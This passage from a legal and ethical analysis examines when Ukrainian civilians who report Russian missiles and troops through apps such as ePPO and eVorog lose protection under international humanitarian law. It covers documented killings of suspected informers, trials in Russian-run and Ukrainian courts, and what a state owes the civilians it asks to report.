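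There is also a humanitarian reason for a narrow definition. Macak and Vignati (2023), in *Civilianization of Digital Operations*, point out that people can form and coordinate online groups of tens of thousands within hours. If pressing a button once removes a person's protection, a government could very quickly expose a large share of its population to attack. Schmitt and Biggerstaff likewise say that plans to enlist the entire population in ePPO should cause particular concern. But the number of people who do something is a poor guide to whether the act is direct participation, and matters more to how long the loss of protection should last.

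### When participation begins and ends

Hathaway and colleagues describe two approaches at opposite ends of a range, a narrow one that is roughly the ICRC's and a broad one that is roughly that of the US manual and the scholars it draws on. Under both, users participate directly in hostilities when they send a report about a missile. The approaches differ much more on the time before and after the report.

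The ICRC counts preparation as direct participation if it is for a specific hostile act, but not if it only creates a general ability to carry out such acts. Downloading the ePPO app in case a drone flies over some day is general preparation. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that, on the narrow approach, participation begins when a user opens the app to report something and ends when the transmission is complete.

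Schmitt and Biggerstaff think participation begins slightly earlier, when a person starts actively looking for Russian missiles or drones to report, and ends when the person gives up the search or finishes the report. They would not usually count people who have only downloaded the app or left it running in the background. However, they would count someone who downloads it for a planned spotting trip, even before that person leaves home.

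On the broadest reading that Hathaway and colleagues describe, a civilian could be participating in hostilities from the moment they download the Diia app until they delete it. They warn that this reading could make a vast part of Ukraine's population lawful targets, since Diia was on about 19 million smartphones in 2023.

Even this reading would cover far fewer than 19 million people, because having Diia doesn't mean that someone has prepared to report anything. ePPO is a separate download, as DeGroote also notes, and its 850,000 verified users in 2026 would be about 4.5 percent of 19 million. The number of people who have used eVorog is unknown. Schmitt and Biggerstaff, who otherwise lean towards the broad approach, don't treat an ordinary download as participation either. The 19 million figure is a better measure of how many people a soldier might wrongly suspect after finding Diia on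 their phones.

### Does a repeat user regain protection?

A much larger disagreement concerns civilians who report repeatedly. The ICRC holds that they lose protection during each report and regain it afterwards. Critics call this the "revolving door" because the same person keeps losing and regaining protection.

Melzer defends the revolving door as a deliberate part of the law that prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at that moment. He also argues that soldiers can't reliably find out whether someone has participated repeatedly in the past, or predict whether that person will do it again, and that they would kill people by mistake if they had to guess.

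Schmitt and Biggerstaff reject the revolving door as unworkable in military operations and unfounded in law. If someone has a pattern of using ePPO, they would allow attacks on that person from the start of the first act until the person definitively stops. A user could show this by staying out of hostilities for an extended period or by a clear act of withdrawal. They accept that participation ends when a person privately decides to give it up for good. But they think the former user should bear the risk that the enemy attacks without knowing this, because civilians have no right to fight. The US manual also denies protection between acts to people with a pattern of direct participation.

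The three positions lead to very different results:

| Stage | Narrow approach | Schmitt and Biggerstaff | Broadest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads ePPO in case it is useful | Keeps protection | Keeps protection | May lose protection |
| Watches the sky for missiles to report | Disputed | Loses protection | Loses protection |
| Opens the app and reports a missile | Loses protection | Loses protection | Loses protection |
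| Goes back to work after one report | Regains protection | Regains protection, unless part of a pattern | May remain without protection |
| Goes about daily life between regular reports | Regains protection | Remains without protection | Remains without protection |

The average ePPO user has sent about five reports in a little over three years. If each took half a minute from opening the app to sending, the user would lose protection for a total of two and a half minutes under the narrow approach. If five reports counted as a pattern, the user could lose protection for most of the three years under the broad approach.

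It is unclear whether five reports make a pattern. Hathaway and colleagues ask whether two uses a year apart would be enough, and how a person could tell the enemy that they had stopped. Deleting the app, the most obvious signal, is not very reliable. Mykhailo Fedorov advises eVorog users to delete their footage and conversations after every report, so an empty phone may belong to someone who still reports. Telling Russian soldiers about the decision to stop would mean admitting to the earlier reports.

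Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position in the targeted killings case. It held that a person who participates sporadically and then breaks away regains protection, but that someone who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them does not, because each rest is preparation for the next act. The eVorog user who had sent 347 reports by late 2024 averaged about one every three days and might therefore lack protection even between reports, if those reports were direct participation at all. The average ePPO user would almost certainly keep protection between reports.

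The narrow approach fits ePPO users best. The phrase "for such time as" is hard to reconcile with losing protection for years because of a few seconds' participation. The critics' strongest cases involve people who spend the time between attacks preparing the next one, such as bomb-makers. An ePPO user has nothing to prepare and usually reports only because Russia has sent a missile or drone overhead. But the critics are right that the narrow approach gives soldiers almost no opportunity to attack such a person lawfully, because the report is over before they could respond unless they catch the person in the act.

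### When a soldier isn't sure

A soldier who sees someone holding a phone near a military convoy rarely knows what the person is doing. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Melzer applies the same presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is participating directly in hostilities. Soldiers must take every practical step to resolve these doubts before attacking.

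Attackers don't need the near-certainty a criminal court would require. According to Melzer, how sure they must be depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake could cause to them or to a civilian. Schmitt also considers the presumption of civilian protection rebuttable, and includes the expected military advantage among the factors. A soldier who watches someone repeatedly look round a corner and then type, while shells land closer each time, has reasonable grounds to attack. Seeing someone hold a phone isn't enough, because the person could be calling a relative.

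Having a phone is very weak evidence that a person reports to the military. Ukrainians were using about 27 million smartphones in 2023, if the 19 million with Diia were 70 percent of the total. Even ePPO's verified users in 2026 would equal only about 3 percent of that number. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), a report from the think tank HCSS in The Hague, cites a Russian defector who said that soldiers in his unit in Bucha had permission to shoot anyone with a phone. HCSS acknowledges that Russian authorities could have planted his story. Such permission would reverse the presumption and be plainly unlawful.

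The United States long took a different view of the presumption. It has not ratified Additional Protocol I, so it is bound mainly by customary law, the rules that come from what states do and accept as law. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), the earlier US manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The manual also warned that a presumption could increase the risk to civilians, presumably by encouraging fighters to hide among them.

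The U.S. Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the available information indicates that the person is a military objective, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*. In announcing the change, the department stressed that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they knew at the time.

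The new wording doesn't specify how much information is enough to overcome the presumption that a person is a civilian. In the Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a US military lawyer objects that legal advisers must now tell commanders to apply the presumption without being able to say how certain they must be to set it aside. He adds that targeting almost always involves some doubt. This is a real gap, but the old text didn't specify a degree of certainty either, and merely let a commander start without a presumption in the civilian's favour.

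The revision would help an unknown person with a phone more than a known user of ePPO. Hathaway and colleagues show that the July 2023 edition still allowed attacks on people with a pattern of direct participation, even between their acts. The revision also gives Ukrainians no direct protection, because the manual guides American forces. The presumption in Additional Protocol I already bound Russian forces.

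### Losing protection is not breaking the law

Direct participation in hostilities does not in itself violate IHL, which, in Melzer's words, "neither prohibits nor privileges" it. Schmitt and Biggerstaff agree that international law allows civilians to provide information that helps Ukrainian forces destroy a military target or even kill Russian soldiers. The enemy may attack civilians who participate directly because of the military threat they pose, not to punish a crime.

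IHL gives soldiers a privilege that protects them from prosecution for lawful acts of war. A civilian who reports lacks this privilege and may face prosecution under domestic law if the enemy captures them.

Ordinary inhabitants do have that privilege in a mass uprising, or *levée en masse*, when people in unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader before they have had time to form regular units. If they carry their weapons openly and respect the laws of war, they qualify as prisoners of war when captured. But they also stop being civilians for the purposes of attack, so the enemy can target them even when they aren't shooting.

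Reporting through an app doesn't make someone part of such an uprising, because the user hasn't taken up arms and registering with a standing state system is hardly spontaneous. Many eVorog users also live under occupation, where the rule doesn't apply. A resident who picked up a rifle as Russian columns approached in February 2022 might have qualified, and would not have lost that status by also reporting a tank. A neighbour who only reported the tank remained a civilian, with stronger protection from attack but no immunity from prosecution.

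## What has happened to civilians who reported or were suspected of it?

In March 2022, Russian soldiers in Motyzhyn, a village west of Kyiv, found pictures of their tanks on Hennadiy Merchynskyi's phone and executed him. Hathaway and colleagues take this account from a Financial Times report published that April. The account doesn't establish that he had sent the pictures to anyone, and people also photograph tanks to show a relative what is happening or to keep a record.

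The head of the same village, Olha Sukhenko, did help to send the locations and movements of Russian troops to the Ukrainian army, according to the Museum of Civilian Voices. On 23 March, soldiers searched her home, took the family's car and left, then came back for her and her husband, Ihor. Friends say that the soldiers wanted only Olha, but Ihor insisted on going with her. Six hours later the soldiers took the couple's son, Oleksandr. Officials and residents said that Russian forces shot all three and threw them into a pit in a forest, CBS News reported in *Russian troops tortured and executed a village mayor and her family*.

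Babel reported that Ukrainian prosecutors later named eight suspects, some of them from the Wagner mercenary company. The prosecutors say the men tortured the family for information about Ukrainian forces and shot the son in front of his mother. On this account, the soldiers wanted information from Sukhenko that they might have sought from any village head, even one who had reported nothing.

### Was there an order to kill?

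Nikita Chibrin served in the 64th Separate Guards Motor Rifle Brigade, one of the Russian units in the Bucha area, and later deserted. He told CNN that his unit had a "direct command to murder" anyone who shared information about its positions, whether soldier or civilian. He also said, "If someone had a phone — we were allowed to shoot them", according to ABC 17 News' *‘There are maniacs who enjoy killing,’ Russian defector says*. Almost every adult in the town would have had a phone, so this permission would cover far more people than suspected informers.

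Chibrin said he had not seen any murders himself. The Moscow Times' *Russian Deserter Says Ready to Testify on War Crimes in Ukraine* (2023) adds that he had heard "widespread rumors" of killings and was seeking asylum in Spain. Seeking asylum gave him a reason to distance himself from the crimes, but no obvious reason to invent an order.

Russian authorities may have planted his story, as HCSS suspects, but a 66-year-old woman in the village of Andriivka had described something similar to Human Rights Watch (2022) months earlier. According to her, the Russian forces who took control of the area on 26 February collected phones from her and her son, and said they would shoot or otherwise kill people who held on to one that worked. She hid her newer phone and handed over an old one.

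Her account supports Chibrin's claim that soldiers treated phones as a threat, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, had ordered them to kill. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian soldier that took part in civilian killings in the Kyiv region* (2022), another soldier admits to taking part in the killings and names the commanders who he says gave the orders. His admission makes it more plausible that soldiers were ordered to kill civilians, but it doesn't confirm that the orders were about phones.

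### What UN investigators found

The best evidence comes from the UN human rights office, OHCHR, whose staff visited the areas north of Kyiv after Russian forces withdrew. OHCHR's *Killings of Civilians* (2022) documents 441 civilians killed by Russian forces in the Kyiv, Chernihiv and Sumy regions between 24 February and 6 April 2022. Investigators interviewed witnesses and relatives and compared their accounts with forensic reports, photographs and court documents. They included a killing if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened as described, a lower standard than a criminal court applies.

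OHCHR describes 100 of the killings individually. It classes 57 as summary executions, in which soldiers killed someone already under their control. The other 43 people, most of whom were walking, cycling or driving, died when soldiers fired at them from a distance.

In six of the 57 executions, soldiers had searched the man's phone beforehand or his wife said that he had sent Russian positions to Ukraine:

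| Date soldiers seized him (2022) | Place | Possible link to reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, or possibly the day before | Peremoha | Soldiers arrested him after inspecting his phone |
| 2 March | Andriivka | His wife said he had sent Russian coordinates to the Ukrainian authorities |
| 4 March | Levkovychi | Soldiers searched his phone and accused him of directing artillery fire |
| 7 March | Bucha | Soldiers found messages about Russian movements on his phone |
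| 10 March | Trostianets | Soldiers searched his phone, and he may have been reporting troop movements |
| 15 March | Zolotynka | Soldiers searched his phone and took him away with a neighbour |

The link between suspected reporting and killings is clearest in Levkovychi and Bucha. In Levkovychi, soldiers searched the phones of two factory guards. They let one go and told the other, "It is because of you that so many of our guys died". Villagers found his body in April with a gunshot wound to the head. Its condition suggested that he had been detained for three to four weeks before his death.

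In Bucha, soldiers found a camouflage uniform in the house of a 27-year-old man. His mother explained it had belonged to her late husband, a veteran. The soldiers then found the messages and took her son to a house on a nearby street. The next morning she saw him alive in the yard there, with an injured hand, and soldiers told her he might be free in two weeks. After the Russians left, his body was in the basement of the house where they had held him.

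The Trostianets case is less certain. The man drove milk and medicine from the city of Sumy to nearby towns, and OHCHR says only that he "may have" used the trips to watch Russian troops. When relatives called his phone, a soldier answered and said, "If you want to see him alive, tell him to tell everything".

The six out of 57, about a tenth, can't be used to estimate how many of the 441 died because soldiers suspected them of reporting, because OHCHR chose the 100 cases as examples. It also could not establish the exact reason for every detention, and witnesses seldom heard the interrogations. In Bucha, soldiers regularly questioned residents about "spying", so suspicion of reporting may have contributed to other deaths. OHCHR found no case in which the victim was a lawful target when killed.

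Suspicion also fell on whole neighbourhoods. In Makariv, Russian troops parked an armoured vehicle in a family's yard and set up an air-defence missile system nearby. On 12 March, soldiers said that someone in the neighbourhood was sending their coordinates to Ukrainian forces, and ordered the family to leave or be shot. The family drove off in a convoy of six cars, with a white cloth on their own car and the word "CHILDREN" on its windows. An armoured vehicle opened fire on the convoy and killed three of them, including an 11-year-old boy. The crew may have known nothing about the accusation that had forced the family to leave.

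Later UN work covers more territory but includes less about phones. In December 2023, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, announced that 142 cases of summary executions of civilians by Russia had been recorded across all occupied areas since the invasion (Fornusek, 2023, *UN records 142 cases of Russia's summary executions of Ukrainian civilians*). According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, OHCHR expressed grave concern in a June 2023 report that Russian forces had executed some detained civilians. Neither the figure nor the concern distinguishes between people who had reported and everyone else.

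### The law after capture

A captured civilian who reported enemy positions may face trial and, unlike a soldier, doesn't become a prisoner of war. Lawyers disagree about which other protections such a civilian has, as Schmitt and Biggerstaff explain in the Lieber Institute article on ePPO. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein holds that civilians who participate directly in hostilities are unlawful combatants. The United States broadly shares this view, under which the Fourth Geneva Convention, the treaty on civilians in enemy hands, protects them only in occupied territory. Elsewhere they have only the minimum guarantees in Article 75 of Additional Protocol I. The ICRC, Schmitt and many others hold that they remain civilians and keep the convention's protections.

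The dispute makes little difference to most eVorog users, because they live under occupation, where both camps accept that the convention applies. It could matter to someone captured during an advance, before the soldiers control the area firmly enough to count as its occupiers.

Even under the convention, an occupier can restrict a suspected spy's contact with the outside world when military security absolutely requires it. The family may then hear nothing for a long time. The occupier must still treat the detainee humanely and give them a fair trial.

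Nobody in this dispute argues that soldiers may execute a captured informer on the spot. Article 75 forbids murder and torture whatever the detainee has done. The Hague Regulations of 1907, a treaty on land warfare, require a trial even for a spy caught in the act. Human Rights Watch notes that a summary execution is a serious violation whether the victim is a civilian, a prisoner of war or another captured fighter.

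Russian soldiers who found pictures of tanks on a civilian's phone could lawfully have confiscated it, and their commanders could have ordered the owner to live elsewhere, interned them as a security risk or sent them for trial. OHCHR concluded that Russian forces took over these areas without adequate procedures or resources for handling security suspects, which made executions more likely.

The Fourth Geneva Convention also limits what an occupier's courts can do:

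- The occupier must generally leave the existing criminal law in force. It may add rules that it needs for security, but must publish them before it enforces them.
- It must try people who break those added rules in non-political military courts that sit in the occupied territory.
- The punishment must fit the offence, and the court must consider that the accused is not a national of the occupying state.
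- The occupier may not punish acts from before the occupation, except violations of the laws of war.
- Convicted people must serve their sentences in the occupied territory.
- The death penalty is possible only for spying, serious sabotage or intentional killing, and only if local law already allowed it for that offence. Ukraine had abolished it long before 2022.

### Convictions in Russian-run courts

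Russian-run courts regularly give people long prison sentences for passing information to Ukraine. Russian state media reported four such sentences in ten days in August 2026:

- 11 years for espionage, for a resident of the Zaporizhzhia region born in 1969, in RT's *Жителя Запорожской области приговорили к 11 годам за шпионаж в пользу Украины* (2026);
- 14 years for treason, for a resident of the Melitopol district who passed on data about Russian soldiers, in RT's *Агент украинской разведки осуждён на 14 лет за госизмену в Запорожской области* (2026);
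- 18 years for espionage and treason, for 37-year-old Yuri Bykadorov in Luhansk, in RT's *В ЛНР мужчину приговорили к 18 годам за передачу данных украинским спецслужбам* (2026);
- 15 years for military espionage, for a Ukrainian citizen in Donetsk, in RIA Novosti's *В ДНР суд приговорил гражданина Украины к 15 годам колонии за шпионаж* (2026).

In October, a court in Crimea gave a 50-year-old man 15 years for treason because he had told Ukraine where air-defence systems were, according to RT's *Суд приговорил к 15 годам жителя Крыма за передачу данных о ПВО* (2026).

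These reports come from the courts and prosecutors, so they are good evidence that the courts imposed the sentences but much weaker evidence of what the defendants did. "Passing data to Ukrainian special services" could describe a recruited agent or somebody who once used the Security Service's public chatbot.

The treason charges are hard to reconcile with the law of occupation. Under Russian law, only Russian citizens can commit treason, and foreigners are charged with espionage instead. Russia treats the occupied regions as its own and has pressed their residents to take Russian passports, which exposes them to treason charges. But under the Geneva Convention, residents keep their protection after annexation and owe the occupier no allegiance.

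Some of the cases go back to the first year of the invasion. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Huge sentences for warning Ukraine’s defenders in 2022 about Russian invaders* names three men, Andriy Shykolenko, Roman Batenko and Victor Yevspansky. If they sent their warnings before Russian forces occupied the area, the convention forbids Russia to punish them, because giving information to one's own army doesn't violate the laws of war. Russia occupied some towns within days, so the date of each message matters.

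The group considers every Russian trial of Ukrainians from occupied territory illegal. That goes further than the convention, which lets an occupier try people for endangering its forces, in principle including by reporting on them. But Russia is applying its own criminal law as if the territory were Russian, so the group is probably right about most of the trials.

### Ukrainians who reported to Russia

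Ukraine also imprisons people for reporting positions, mainly under two offences. Treason under martial law carries at least 15 years in prison. The lesser offence, unauthorised dissemination of information about the location or movement of Ukrainian forces, carries at least five years for revealing where troops are. In the Khmelnytskyi region, a man convicted of treason asked the appeal court to reclassify his acts as the lesser offence, but the court refused, according to SUD.UA's *Khmelnytskyi Court of Appeal Confirmed the Legality of the Verdict for Treason* (2026).

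Ivan Nosenko's case shows how mild the outcome can be. In 2023, he told a relative on Telegram where Ukrainian equipment and soldiers were in his part of the Kherson region and when the soldiers went to their positions. MOST reported that he admitted this in court and received a five-year sentence but did not have to go to prison.

Courts have been much harsher on people who communicated with Russian intelligence. According to the SSU, a labourer near Izium received a 15-year sentence after contacting a Telegram channel that Russian services had set up to collect Ukrainian positions. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine reported that a man in the Cherkasy region received the same sentence for sending coordinates, photographs and videos of air-defence systems.

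Russia also collects such reports through chatbots, much as Ukraine does through eVorog. A court in Kherson sentenced Andriy Belyayev for using the Russian chatbots to report military vehicles and the arrival of locomotives. According to MOST, he also reported the results of strikes, which helped Russian forces adjust their fire on residential districts. This is more serious than reporting a tank, because helping to aim fire at civilians can make someone complicit in a war crime.

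People can also inform without knowing it. The SSU accuses two brothers of chatting with relatives, neighbours and acquaintances in the Kharkiv region to learn about Ukrainian forces and public gatherings. In October 2023, one of the brothers allegedly gave Russia the time and place of a soldier's reburial in the village of Hroza. The strike that followed killed more than 50 people. The SSU says the brothers knew the strike would kill people who had been giving them information.

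These Ukrainian accounts are based largely on what investigators and courts have published, and the agencies involved have an interest in advertising their successes. The accounts don't show how many people Ukraine has prosecuted for passing on positions. National treason totals wouldn't show this either, because treason also covers people who defect or help the enemy in other ways. The same is true of the totals on the Russian side.

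Under international humanitarian law, a civilian who passes information to Russia has the same status as one who passes it to Ukraine. The main difference is that Ukraine is trying its own citizens under its own law, while Russia is trying people to whom it owes the duties of an occupier.

### Did the apps make civilians less safe?

Most of the killings in the UN table are too early for eVorog to have caused them. Soldiers seized four of the six men before eVorog launched on 10 March 2022, and a fifth that day. ePPO appeared only in October, more than six months after Russian forces left these regions.

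The Security Service's chatbot is a more plausible influence because it was running by the second day of the invasion. HotAir's *How Kyiv was saved by Ukrainian ingenuity as well as Russian blunders* (2022), which reposts part of the Financial Times report, describes how a man named Lysovyy used it. An elderly couple without a smartphone, friends of his parents, had phoned to say where they had seen a Russian convoy. He entered the location in the chatbot, and Ukrainian forces attacked the convoy about 30 minutes later. Russian soldiers who survived an attack like that had good reason to suspect the residents. But the couple had only made an ordinary phone call, and people would have made such calls without a chatbot.

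Russian forces also killed many people who, as far as anyone knows, had reported nothing. OHCHR's examples include a couple cycling to a funeral and a man who had gone out to buy cigarettes. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) summarises a New York Times investigation in Bucha, which found that soldiers executed unarmed men of fighting age and killed people who simply crossed their path. The SSU accused a Russian officer of ordering his men to fire on all civilians in a village near Lyman in September 2025.

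In OHCHR's examples, men and boys made up 88 percent of the people soldiers executed and 70 percent of those they shot from a distance. Soldiers who could see and question their victims apparently singled out men more often. This is equally consistent with soldiers looking for informers and with soldiers looking for fighters. Soldiers also treated old service records, camouflage clothing and homemade petrol bombs as grounds for suspicion.

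Some people may have died because they looked as if they were reporting. In the village of Spartak, in the Sumy region, three residents watched a stationary Russian column for a few minutes, then walked away. Soldiers opened fire with a machine gun and hit one in the back. Elsewhere in the region, a Russian sergeant, Vadim Shishimarin, shot a man who was talking on his phone at the roadside. A Ukrainian court found that he had acted without an order and sentenced him to life in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 15 years.

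Soldiers also stole phones for their own use, so a missing phone does not necessarily mean that they were hunting for informers. The New York Times identified 22 Russian servicemen who had made calls on phones belonging to murdered residents of Bucha. Journalists traced soldiers in Andriivka through 25 pictures taken on a phone the soldiers had stolen from a 76-year-old man.

There is therefore strong evidence that soldiers killed some people because they believed those people had reported, but only weak evidence that the apps increased the number of deaths. The apps could have done so because they encouraged more people to report and because Ukraine advertised them publicly, so Russian soldiers could learn that any resident with a phone might be an informer. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know what soldiers had heard about the apps and whether they treated residents differently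 afterwards, which interviews with prisoners of war and captured orders might show.

Any added danger falls mostly on people under Russian control, especially men, and on their families and neighbours. An ePPO user in Lviv or Kyiv is much safer, because Russian soldiers can't search their phone and Russia can't easily locate them from a single press of the button. Users near the front could face more danger if Russian forces took their town while the app was still on their phones.

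## What does a state owe the civilians it asks to report?

No rule of IHL expressly forbids a state from asking civilians for reports or civilians from sending them. Most legal scholars therefore consider apps such as eVorog lawful, according to DeGroote. But Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to a war to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from the dangers of military operations. That duty matters when a state asks people to do something for which the enemy may lawfully attack them.

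### May a state ask at all?

A minority of scholars argue that IHL implicitly forbids such requests, and some of them rely on the principle of distinction. *Will the centre hold?* (2023) argues that civilian involvement in digital warfare erodes that principle because soldiers find it harder to tell who is a civilian. DeGroote reports that Cameron and Chetail conclude that a state violates the principle whenever it encourages direct participation in hostilities. Their conclusion seems to stretch a rule that is mainly about whom a party may attack. Russian soldiers are still the ones who must follow that rule, though Ukraine's requests may make it harder for them to do so.

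Another argument relies on the precautions a state owes civilians under Article 58. The international lawyer Kubo Macak argues that civilians keep their protection from attack until they actually participate directly in hostilities, so the state still owes them precautions when it asks them to report. This answers a possible objection that the state owes them no precautions because direct participation removes their protection. DeGroote finds Macak's answer convincing, and it probably is. However, showing that Article 58 applies to the request doesn't establish that the state must do without the reports.

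A third argument starts from the duty to ensure respect for IHL, which includes preventing violations that a state can reasonably foresee. Soldiers who know that residents report on them may shoot someone who is only making a phone call. But if that danger made it unlawful to ask residents to report, an army could take away its enemy's lawful options by committing crimes in response to them.

Hathaway and colleagues suggest that Article 58 could require a state not to encourage participation, but they argue that, at a minimum, the state must warn people of the risk. The duty to warn is much easier to defend, because Article 58 requires only what is feasible, and adding a warning is feasible for a government that can build a reporting app.

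### What Article 58 could require of an app

Article 58 requires states to try to move civilians away from military objectives, to avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions. Lawyers usually apply it to things like evacuating a district or keeping an air-defence battery away from housing.

Hathaway and colleagues point out that an enemy may treat a participant's phone as a military objective too. On that reading, a state that asks someone to report from their kitchen is putting a military objective in a block of flats. Russia is unlikely to fire a missile at one phone, so this problem matters less than the general duty to take other precautions. For a reporting app, these could include warning users, keeping little data about them, and asking for a sighting only when drones and satellites can't supply it.

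Article 58's duties to move and protect civilians cover those under a party's *control*, and residents of occupied Melitopol are under Russia's. The text therefore applies least clearly to eVorog users in occupied areas, who face the greatest danger from reporting. Ukraine controls the chatbot and decides what to ask for, which is a good reason for it to apply the same precautions to these users, but a lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether Article 58 requires it.

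### The ICRC's advice

*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025) summarises a joint report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL. It recommends that states avoid, as far as feasible, involving civilians in activities that bring them close to hostilities. States that involve them anyway should integrate them into the armed forces, or at least inform them of the risks and their legal obligations.

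Integrating reporters into the armed forces would make many of them less safe. The enemy may attack a soldier at almost any time, including during sleep, whereas on the ICRC's reading an ePPO user loses protection only while reporting. Enlisting the app's 850,000 verified users would give them immunity from prosecution, which few of them need, but expose them to lawful attack even when they aren't reporting. Residents of occupied towns do need that immunity, but a soldier who secretly gathers information in civilian clothes can still be tried as a spy. Integration makes more sense for a small corps of trained observers. For mass reporting, the realistic part of the advice is to inform people.

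The ICRC has also taken the subject to governments. A resolution of the 2024 International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent led to a working group on digital technology under the Global IHL Initiative, which six states and the ICRC had launched in September 2024. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, reports in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that the group published a draft text on 1 April 2026. Zhou lists growing civilian involvement among the issues under discussion and notes that the civilians who take part often don't fully understand the risks. The group aims to give guidance on how existing law applies, so its text would not bind states as a treaty does.

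In November, states published practical steps for strengthening respect for IHL, according to the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). On 7 December, a conference in Jordan adopted the *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (ICRC, 2026) on behalf of the Global IHL Initiative's 133 members, up from the 118 states counted in the initiative's *Humanity in war* in mid-August. The declaration commits these states to making respect for the rules of war a political priority, but it does not oblige them to put a warning in a particular app.

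### Children and the duty to teach the law

A 13-year-old can press ePPO's red button as easily as an adult. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that children with smartphones can now take part in hostilities without being near an armed force, and may not understand the danger or the legal consequences. It gives cyber operations as its example, but the same reasoning applies to reporting.

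The ICRC describes children's participation in hostilities as unlawful. The rule is clearest for those under 15. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I requires states to take all feasible measures to keep them from participating directly, and reporting a missile in flight usually counts as direct participation. A treaty from 2000 raised the age to 18, but its rule for states covers only members of their armed forces, which leaves a gap for civilians aged 15 to 17 who report through an app.

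An app that already checks identity could easily check age too. Users under 18 could still receive warnings but not send reports. The military would lose some sightings, although a teenager who hears a drone could still tell a parent, who could report it.

States must also spread knowledge of IHL. Rodenhäuser and colleagues mainly want them to teach it to hackers and technology workers, who can easily attack a hospital's computers or a bank. Hathaway and colleagues would extend this to everyone a state invites to help in a war, and would have the state investigate and prosecute violations. People who report need to learn much less than hackers, but they should know, for instance, that falsely reporting soldiers in a school to get it bombed could make them complicit in a war crime. eVorog could also ask whether civilians live in a reported building, which would help the military plan a strike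 that spares them.

### Are reporters morally liable to attack?

The law permits attacks on some civilians who report, but that doesn't settle whether such attacks wrong them. Peperkamp (2024), in *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare*, compares the answers of two schools of just war theory, the ethics of when and how people may fight.

Conventional theory, which Peperkamp takes mainly from the philosopher Michael Walzer, treats soldiers on both sides as moral equals, even if one side started the war unjustly. Because they threaten each other, they are all *liable* to attack, meaning that an attack does not wrong them. Civilians are immune because they threaten nobody. They lose that immunity if they supply what soldiers need to fight, such as weapons, but not if they supply what soldiers need to live, such as food. Peperkamp compares ePPO users to munitions workers and concludes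 that, on Walzer's view, they are liable while they use the app.

Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan reject the moral equality of soldiers and apply the same moral rules to war as to violence in ordinary life. If someone attacks your neighbour and you help stop the attack, the attacker doesn't gain a right to hurt you. Ukrainians who report a Russian missile are therefore not liable to attack, and neither are the gunners who shoot it down.

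On this view, two people can make much the same report through an app and differ morally. Someone who uses Russia's Radar app to help protect a missile factory is helping an unjust war. But Cécile Fabre, another revisionist, argues that most civilians contribute too little to become liable, even if they support the wrong side.

Peperkamp takes up the idea that the consequences a civilian faces should be proportionate to their contribution. A minor contribution might justify confiscating a civilian's phone, while only a direct and significant one could justify killing them. She acknowledges that soldiers can rarely tell how much one report contributed. The eighteenth report of a drone probably changes nothing, while the only report from a village may make the interception possible, even though both users did the same thing.

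Revisionism gives the more convincing account of who is in the wrong. It would make a poor rule for soldiers, because nearly every army believes its cause is just. Peperkamp adds that if the law condemned everything soldiers on the unjust side did, they would have less reason to spare anyone. One can consistently think that an attack on an ePPO user would be morally wrong and that the law should still treat both sides equally.

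Neither theory directly establishes what Ukraine owes the civilians it asks to report. If reporting makes them liable, the state is asking them to give up their moral immunity. If it doesn't, the state is asking people who have done nothing wrong to risk being killed. Either way, they have a strong claim to know about the risk before they decide whether to report.

### Restraint and the right to help

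Peperkamp concludes that states should in principle keep civilians out of hostilities, should be extremely cautious about mobilising them, and must at least inform them. She worries most about the danger to people who have never reported anything, because widespread reporting can make a whole population look threatening. She thinks the risks will often outweigh the benefits, but says she can't determine how much the military advantage is worth.

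The most serious reply is that people under attack may choose to accept risks in their own defence. States let adults volunteer as soldiers, which is far more dangerous than sending a report. Peperkamp herself mentions a Ukrainian former service member who told her that civilians might know the risks and accept them. Refusing their help also puts other people at risk. If closing ePPO to protect its users lowered the interception rate by even one percentage point, dozens more drones a month could get through and endanger people under the flight paths.

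This reply is persuasive for ePPO in government-held Ukraine. A ban would be hard to justify to its users, who get warnings in return, are hard for Russia to find, and may be reporting missiles headed for their own town.

The argument from consent is weaker for eVorog under occupation, because the danger extends to the reporter's family and neighbours, who haven't agreed to anything. In Makariv, soldiers who suspected someone in the neighbourhood of reporting told a family to leave or be shot.

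Even so, closing eVorog wouldn't stop people from reporting. Ukrainians phoned in sightings without a chatbot, and someone who posts on a public Telegram channel may be easier to trace than someone who uses eVorog. Ukraine could keep eVorog open for people who choose to report but stop urging people in occupied towns to look for particular weapons. That would achieve much of what Peperkamp wants from restraint, but the military would lose some sightings it can't get another way.

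### What Ukraine tells its users

Hathaway and colleagues write that Ukraine does not seem to have warned its citizens about the risks of using ePPO and eVorog, while officials encouraged them to report. In his safety advice, Mykhailo Fedorov warned eVorog users about getting caught but did not explain that they may lose legal protection from attack. Deleting pictures from a phone also does not protect users if hackers steal records from a server.

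Fedorov's practical advice is probably more useful to a resident of an occupied town than a summary of Article 51(3), because soldiers who execute people over a photograph aren't applying the law correctly. The legal warning matters more to ePPO users, who may think they have only joined an alert service.

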